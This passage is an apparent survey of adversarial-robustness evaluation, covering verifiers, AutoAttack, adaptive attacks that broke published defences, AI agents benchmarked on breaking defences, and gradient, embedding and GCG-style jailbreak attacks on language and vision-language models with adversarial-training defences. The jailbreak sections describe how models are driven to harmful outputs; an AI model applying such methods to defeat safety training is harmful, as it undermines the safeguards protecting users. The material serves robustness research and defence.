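Loose proofs accounted for most of the gap at every budget, but the share due to missed attacks grew from about 15 per cent at the two smallest budgets to 42 per cent at the largest. These networks had been trained specifically to satisfy this kind of verifier. On small networks without such training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

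Setting small weights to zero can narrow the gap between a verifier's lower and upper bounds on adversarial error. For one MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, the verifier could only show that the error at ε = 0.1 was between 14.36 and 30.81 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80 per cent of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25 per cent of the second layer's to zero. Clean error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent, but the range narrowed to between 15.03 and 18.26 per cent. Although the sparse network is a different network, the result suggests that much of the original range came from the difficulty of the proof.

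Verifiers have since become much faster, and researchers now apply them to larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for six highly accurate convolutional networks trained for verification. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The last column gives the range of possible robust accuracy, since each undecided image could be robust or not.

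| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
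| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries undecided, and the undecided share was largest for the most accurate networks. At 2/255, it certified almost 6 percentage points more images for the standard network than for the wide one, but their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so either network could be more robust. The ranges are much narrower at 8/255, probably because training for the larger budget makes networks easier to verify. That training also lowers clean accuracy by more than 26 points.

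The number of undecided images does not measure how many attacks PGD missed, because the results have no separate figure for PGD and the verifier can run out of time on a robust image as easily as on a vulnerable one. Many undecided images probably have their nearest adversarial example just inside or just outside the edge of the ball, since a small relaxation error is enough to prevent a proof there and PGD is weakest just inside the edge.

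SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 contest, allows a rough comparison between attacks and proofs. It runs PGD and then tries to prove the property from relaxed bounds, without branching. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. On these problems, simple attacks came much closer to the state of the art than simple proofs did.

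That comparison probably overstates PGD's performance in one way, because the leading verifiers also begin with attacks and their totals may omit examples that every tool missed. It probably also understates PGD's performance, because the designers of some test sets had already removed cases that PGD could solve. For one set of vision networks, they removed every image that PGD could attack successfully with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. SuperSimple was also run on fewer of the test sets than α,β-CROWN.

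The narrow ranges in the table apply only to networks trained for verification. On the PGD-trained network that Melis and colleagues tested, the verifier certified almost nothing. For networks of that kind, which include most of those in the attack literature, nobody yet knows how much of the gap between the attack and verification results comes from adversarial examples the attack missed.

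## Published robustness figures under stronger attacks

On networks too large for complete verifiers, researchers can only run a stronger attack and count the errors that the first one missed.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings, so that an evaluator has nothing to tune:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted ratio loss (DLR), with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
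3. FAB, with 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss in a ball of fixed size. For a target class t, FAB treats the logit difference z_t − z_y as linear around the current point, which makes the boundary between the two classes flat. It moves to this approximate boundary while staying as close as possible to the original image. Whenever it crosses the real boundary, it steps part of the way back towards the original and looks for a closer crossing. FAB succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within ε. It uses the gradients of the logits, which do not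 shrink to zero when the softmax output is close to 0 or 1.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, so the reported accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. One CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 59.09, 33.61, 31.19 and 64.22 per cent under the four attacks separately, but 29.35 per cent under AutoAttack, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

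Most attacks in the ensemble fail badly on some network. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left a CIFAR-10 network at 89.48 per cent accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the ratio loss reduced it to zero. On another network, FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28 to 20.44 per cent. Auto-PGD with the ratio loss was the most dependable and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

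AutoAttack's results can be checked against certified accuracy on two networks trained for verification. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack left 93.96 per cent accuracy and a verifier certified 93.32 per cent, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64 per cent of the test images. For a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists 32.64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24 per cent certified accuracy.

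### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for all but one of them (the paper's introduction counts two exceptions). The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

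The first five networks in the table come from well-known forms of adversarial training. The other five defences collapsed.

| Training method or defence | Dataset | Published accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% | 1.12 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Single-step training, random start (Wong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.85 |
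| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.50% | 33.90 |
| Separated classes | CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 |

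Adversarial interpolation perturbs training images towards other images, and bilateral training perturbs both images and labels. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its gradient jumps whenever different outputs become the largest.

The re-evaluation changed the networks' ranking as well as their figures. Adversarial interpolation had the highest published accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, but under AutoAttack it scored 7.6 points lower than the PGD-trained network from 2017. The 2017 network's drop depends on which published figure is used. Croce and Hein list 47.04 per cent, but Mądry and colleagues' paper gave 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD, which would make the drop only 1.8 points.

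The split between adversarial training and other defences has exceptions. A network trained to have low curvature, without adversarial examples, lost only 2.9 points. Another, which combined adversarial training with a replacement for the softmax loss, fell from 55.0 to 43.48 per cent. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy had left that network at 57.07 per cent, so the choice of the attack's loss probably explains most of the drop.

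For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness undoes the misclassification. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests, in one case from 47.6 to 9.92 per cent.

### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. Common techniques include BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate layer in the backward pass, and averaging gradients over the defence's randomness. A 2020 study led by Florian Tramèr used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, many of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that the study also reported AutoAttack overestimating robustness in several cases, but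 without giving details. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, passed AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack broke it within months. The defence gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several of the network's layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives that class. For each class, it outputs the third-highest of the resulting scores across the layers, so no single layer can decide the result.

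In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked versions of the defense that they had trained with its designers' code. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Each row that begins with "plus" adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
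| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus computing the perturbation on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps handled the randomness better. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. The resulting perturbations also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. A hundred images are too few for precise figures, but the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the uncertainty.

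An attack that started from a blank image and targeted a class such as "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, produced cat-like features. This had also made the defence seem credible, because robust networks often give similar results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradients that produce such features are not reliable evidence of robustness. A test with planted adversarial examples would have been a better guide, since the original evaluation code found only 60 per cent of them.

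The attack in the first version of this evaluation also contained a mistake. Each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the perturbations and runs the original defence on the images.

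Some defences add a part to a network that is already robust, so the result can be compared with the original. *MeanSparse* (2024) changes a trained network so that internal features close to their average value take exactly that value. This blocks small variations, but it also makes the gradient zero around the average. Another defence, from 2021, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table shows RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

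| Added part | Original network | Defended network, AutoAttack | Defended network, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the larger of two networks | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the smaller | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each row, the added part seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack reduced accuracy below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the differential-equation block, it added perturbations computed on the original network, which an attacker can compute without differentiating through the block. All the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they do not prove that the additions made the networks less robust, but they remove the evidence of an improvement.

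In 2026, an attack called DAWA reduced the robustness of the defence with dummy classes from 58.61 to 29.52 per cent. This defence failed for a different reason. Its gradients worked, but AutoAttack optimised the wrong objective because it counted predictions of dummy classes as errors.

Evaluations that rely on plain PGD can overstate robustness even more. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence that compresses and reconstructs the image kept 78.84 per cent accuracy under white-box PGD but only 0.98 per cent under BPDA with a trained stand-in for the compressor. Black-box PGD had already reduced accuracy to 48.76 per cent, a sign that the white-box attack was failing. Two compressors designed to produce more realistic images lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression on images of web-shop pages for AI agents. On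 a sample of 60, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3 per cent against one who did.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on networks that researchers submit and also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in July 2026. The newest of these dates from 2024. Together with the lists for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the total was 186.

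The top CIFAR-10 network, a very large one trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network ranks 79th, with 44.04 per cent robust accuracy. The best known robust accuracy has therefore risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2017, but the top network still fails on at least a quarter of the test images under attack.

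The larger MeanSparse network's rank depends on which of its two recorded figures a reader uses. RobustBench ranks it second, using the result from the best known attack. Bunzel calls it the most robust because he uses the AutoAttack figure of 75.28 per cent, so a superseded result can still be cited.

The project description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, lists three conditions for entry. A network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, use no randomness, and solve no optimisation problem while it classifies. These conditions exclude many of the defences on which AutoAttack is least reliable. They would have excluded "ensemble everything everywhere", which is random, but the dummy-class defence apparently meets all three.

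### How far to trust a standard suite

RobustBench argues that evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks under restrictions of this kind. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and two teams may design different ones, which makes their results hard to compare.

The argument holds up well for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For eleven of the leaderboard's entries, the networks' designers also ran a separate attack towards each wrong class, which lowered accuracy to only 0.01 to 0.13 points below AutoAttack's figure. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.04 points of the lowest figures from other attacks by Gowal and colleagues and by Tashiro and colleagues. The gap was larger on the MNIST network, where Tashiro and colleagues' figure was 0.37 points lower than AutoAttack's.

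Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use the network's gradients. If misleading gradients cause one of them to fail, the others are likely to fail too, so their agreement is weak evidence of robustness. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, but it is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes networks with gradient masking so strong that they keep 80 to 90 per cent accuracy under standard PGD, although an attacker can break them completely. Networks with ordinary layers can also have errors that strong attacks miss, as those in SoundnessBench do.

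Designers can also overfit their defenses to a fixed test without intending to cheat. If they try many settings and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, they may be choosing the setting that most hinders AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* describes "carefully selecting" its threshold so that AutoAttack accuracy rises while clean accuracy stays the same, and a later attack removed the apparent gain on CIFAR-10. RobustBench accepts outside adaptive evaluations partly to prevent this kind of overfitting.

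Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack, but many papers use no other. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, base all their robust accuracies on it and find that networks are most robust when their activation functions have moderate curvature. All their networks are adversarially trained, so AutoAttack probably gives close to the best available estimate. However, the curvature they vary can also affect how well gradient attacks work, and an adaptive attack would help separate this effect from a real change in robustness.

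### AI agents that test defences

Adaptive attacks would be easier to require if software could design them, and the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark measures whether AI agents can. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. They narrowed these to 211 varied candidates, most of which still would not run after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises.

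An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the usual ℓ∞ budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the perturbed images falls below half of the clean accuracy. The agents first run the defence, then make it differentiable, try FGSM and finally extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the study, completed these four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real implementations, respectively.

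The agent failed on most defences before it began the attack, usually because it could not turn complicated code into a form that accepts an image and returns a prediction. In one case it got past the differentiability stage by writing a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. It never found the right fix for defences with misleading gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

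The newest results for image defences come from the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025).

| Attacker | Exercise versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Messy research code therefore seems to have been a larger obstacle than not knowing how to attack.

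A perfect score may be impossible, since the benchmark deliberately includes a few adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. The scores also don't reflect smaller overestimates like those for MeanSparse, where a gain of one or two points may not be real.

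These models are well over a year behind the best ones at the end of 2026, so the results probably understate what agents can now do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents could read the code and results of earlier attacks on language models and test their own ideas under a fixed computing budget. They devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but did much worse without access to the earlier attacks.

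## Norm-ball attacks on language and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and produces a written answer. An attacker can perturb the image as before, because pixel values vary almost continuously. Text is harder to attack because a language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them.

### Images given to a vision-language model

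Because the model generates its answer one token at a time, the attack maximises the sum of the cross-entropy losses over the tokens of a correct answer. It backpropagates this loss through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects the CLIP image encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. They used 500 images from each of six datasets, four of which test question answering. Their first attack was one 100-step run of Auto-PGD in 16-bit arithmetic, with a single correct answer as the label. Their second attack, an ensemble, used several correct answers, set aside the images on which the model already failed, and attacked the rest again in 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy on the four question-answering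 datasets at 8/255.

| Image encoder | No attack | One Auto-PGD run | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on web-scale data | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the whole model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

On VQAv2, one of the four datasets, the ordinary model kept 26.34 per cent accuracy under the single run and none under the ensemble, so the single run overstated its robust accuracy. One likely reason is that a question can have several acceptable answers. An attack that makes "sofa" unlikely may leave the model answering "couch", which also counts as correct. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic may also have spoiled some gradients, but the ensemble addressed both problems at once, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

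Adversarial training of the whole model used three-step PGD and helped only when the encoder was already robust. When training started from ordinary CLIP, average accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, and accuracy under the ensemble stayed at zero. Adding random noise to each image at test time seemed to protect the ordinary model, even when the attack averaged its loss over the noise. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the noise does not protect against a fully white-box attacker who adapts to the defence.

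Plain PGD can make models look much more robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran it on 500 VQAv2 questions in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, and the score of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B fell only from 87.4 to 79.0 per cent at 8/255. The two studies also used different scoring rules, so the attack may not explain all of the difference.

Fox and colleagues' results for a second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, are a clearer sign that the attack was failing. Accuracy was 33.0 per cent at a budget of 8/255 but 37.4 per cent at 128/255. Worst-case accuracy on the same questions cannot rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. They instead interpret the small drop in accuracy at large budgets as a sign of robustness. Without any attack, the model's accuracy was only 42.8 per cent, compared with the 75.2 per cent reported by its developer,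 Meta. Fox and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to details of their own set-up.

### Balls around embeddings and activations

A language model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker who has the weights can perturb these numbers with PGD. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the problem for a prompt x as

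maximise log p(y | E(x) + δ) over all δ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i,

where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings and y is a harmful response that the model should refuse to give. Each token has its own ℓ2 ball. With ε = 0.05, a prompt of 100 tokens can therefore move a total ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

A latent-space attack perturbs a model's activations, the numbers it computes at its internal layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a function f that turns text into activations and a function g that turns activations into output probabilities. The attack uses PGD to find a δ in an ℓ2 ball that makes the model misbehave when g is applied to f(x) + δ.

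People can judge whether an image perturbation is small by looking at it, but they can't do this for perturbations to embeddings or activations. The radius is therefore chosen like any other training setting, and it varies widely. Fu and Wang use 0.05 per token. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at four layers with 16 PGD steps, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 at four layers with eight steps. A larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, because the typical size of activations differs between layers and between models.

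Most points in an embedding ball don't correspond to any text. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and the radius is 0.05, the ball contains only the original token, and rounding the perturbed embedding to the nearest token gives back the original prompt. So a successful attack can overstate what someone could achieve by typing, although anyone running a downloaded model can feed it perturbed embeddings directly. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats text attacks as the realistic threat and embedding attacks as worst-case stress tests.

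A model can withstand a norm-ball attack on its embeddings and still fail when a user rephrases a request, translates it, adds paragraphs to it or presents it as a programming task. These changes are not small in embedding space. Many also alter the number of tokens, so no perturbation of the original embeddings can represent them. Even a proof that the ball contains no harmful perturbation would not show that the model is safe against such changes.

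### Continuous and latent adversarial training

Searching for harmful text at every training step takes a great deal of computation. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced that search with embedding perturbations, which are orders of magnitude quicker to find. In the resulting method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), PGD performs the inner maximisation by looking for the δ that makes the harmful response y most likely. The trainer then adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

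−α · log[p(ỹ | E(x) + δ) / p(y | E(x) + δ)],

where ỹ is a safe response and α is a weight, plus the ordinary training loss on harmless questions. Without this second part, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. Latent adversarial training works in much the same way, with δ added to the activations.

It is not obvious why training on perturbed embeddings that match no text should help against text attacks. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack. The bound has ε⁴ in a denominator, so training with a larger ball lowers it, although it also depends on the trained embedding matrix, which can itself change with ε. This result may help explain the benefit, but the attacks in the theory change the inputs continuously, while text is discrete.

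The experimental evidence is stronger. Fu and Wang trained six open models with CAT, then tested them on 100 harmful requests with six text attacks absent from the training. One of these attacks, GCG, searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. Its success rate fell from 84.6 to 12.6 per cent on Vicuna-7B and from 71.2 to 20.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 41.0 to 23.6 per cent on Llama-2-7B.

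This protection can make a model much less useful. A judge preferred Mistral-7B's ordinary answers to those of a reference model 91 per cent of the time before CAT and 16 per cent after it. Fu and Wang's variant, which penalises uneven singular values in the embedding matrix, raised this to 29 per cent with similar robustness.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight during training to the examples with the highest loss. On Mistral-7B, CAT alone reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 85 to 10 per cent, but GCG still succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time. Reweighting cut that to 17.5 per cent. On Llama-2-7B, the paper's CAT training left GCG's success rate unchanged at 32.5 per cent, while the better form of reweighting lowered it to 20 per cent.

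These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of about 7 per cent. No attack succeeded against one reweighted version of Llama-3-8B, but its score on simple harmless requests fell to 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn that emphasising hard examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

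*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can be uneven. The table compares the paper's method with ordinary latent adversarial training, which steers the model towards a fixed harmful reply. The attack columns give the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100. The CodeChameleon attack disguises requests as programming tasks.

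| Model and training | GCG | CodeChameleon | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.94 | 23.34 | 5.58% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.90 | 19.87 | 21.51% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.32 | 6.33 | 12.48% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.79 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| Latent adversarial training | 4.54 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.15 | 8.32 | 19.52% |
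| Mistral-7B, original | 63.34 | 25.87 | 1.21% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.73 | 22.81 | 4.67% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 3.15 | 8.88 | 4.15% |

Ordinary latent training lowered the GCG score by about 85 per cent on all three models, but it lowered the CodeChameleon score by only 12 to 15 per cent. An evaluation with GCG alone would have made these models look far safer than they were.

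Chen and colleagues' inner attack learns many directions at once, without a target reply. It adds each direction to the activations at an early layer and measures the average shift this causes at a later layer. It maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm is largest when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and about 1.41 if they are identical.

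In a further experiment, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and much better than training on a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the number of directions. They did not try 64 similar directions, so the experiment only partly supports this conclusion. They concede that adding a perturbation to the activations reaches only activations near the original ones.

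All these scores depend on a program that judges whether a reply is harmful. Simko and colleagues found that such judges often flag replies that discuss a forbidden subject but are useless in practice. This can make an attack look more dangerous than it is.

### Estimating the effect of a word swap

An attack restricted to real text can still use gradients. Replacing token a with token b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b. If g is the gradient of the attacker's objective at e_a, the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts

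change in the objective ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

One backward pass gives the embedding gradient g at a token position, and one inner product with g per candidate token then estimates the effect of each possible replacement there. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using these gradients to guide the search for substitutions.

The estimate is rough because a swap has to go all the way to another token, and the bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the distance. PGD can take smaller steps when the loss surface curves.

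Suppose embeddings have only two entries, (u, v), and the objective is u + 2v − 3v². The current token is at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2).

| Replacement token | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | +2 | −1 |

The estimate is higher for the second replacement, but that replacement lowers the attacker's objective. In a continuous space, PGD could stop at v = 1/3, where the objective peaks in that direction, but no token lies there. Changing several tokens at once adds another error, because the estimates ignore how the changes interact. An attacker therefore has to run the model on the proposed text to measure a swap's effect.

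### A test with known solutions

By 2023, researchers had tried gradient-guided text attacks on chat models with little success. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best, ARCA and GBDA, allowing each to change up to 30 tokens of a conversation. One target was Vicuna, which its developers had trained to avoid harmful output. ARCA made it produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8 per cent of the time, and GBDA at most 1 per cent. These low rates could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

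To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that were known to have solutions. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, a small language model, wrote next. After "Barack", for example, it almost always writes "Obama", but a few unusual contexts make it write a closing bracket. An attack passes the test if it finds any context that produces the rare output. The brute-force search has already found one, so an attack that fails has missed a solution that exists.

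The table gives the share of tests that each attack passed, first with the same number of tokens as the known solution and then with more.

| Tokens the attack may use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack failed more than two thirds of the tests. The tests show that the failed attacks on Vicuna were almost no evidence of robustness. They don't directly measure how robust Vicuna was, because they used harmless outputs and GPT-2, which had no safety training.

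The same study attacked vision-language models, some of them built on Vicuna, through their image inputs. PGD produced the chosen toxic output every time, within 500 steps. The encoder turns an image into vectors that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings, so the attacker can adjust those vectors smoothly by changing the image. Because images may produce vectors that no text can, Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed.

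A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) supported the conjecture by introducing GCG, which made a model produce an exact target output 88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an older method, AutoPrompt, and zero for GBDA. Evaluators can now also adapt the attack to each defence. Simko and colleagues, for example, use reinforcement learning to train one language model to find prompts that defeat another. Higher success rates on harmful requests still don't show how many working prompts these attacks miss. Measuring that would require tests with known solutions, like those of 2023.
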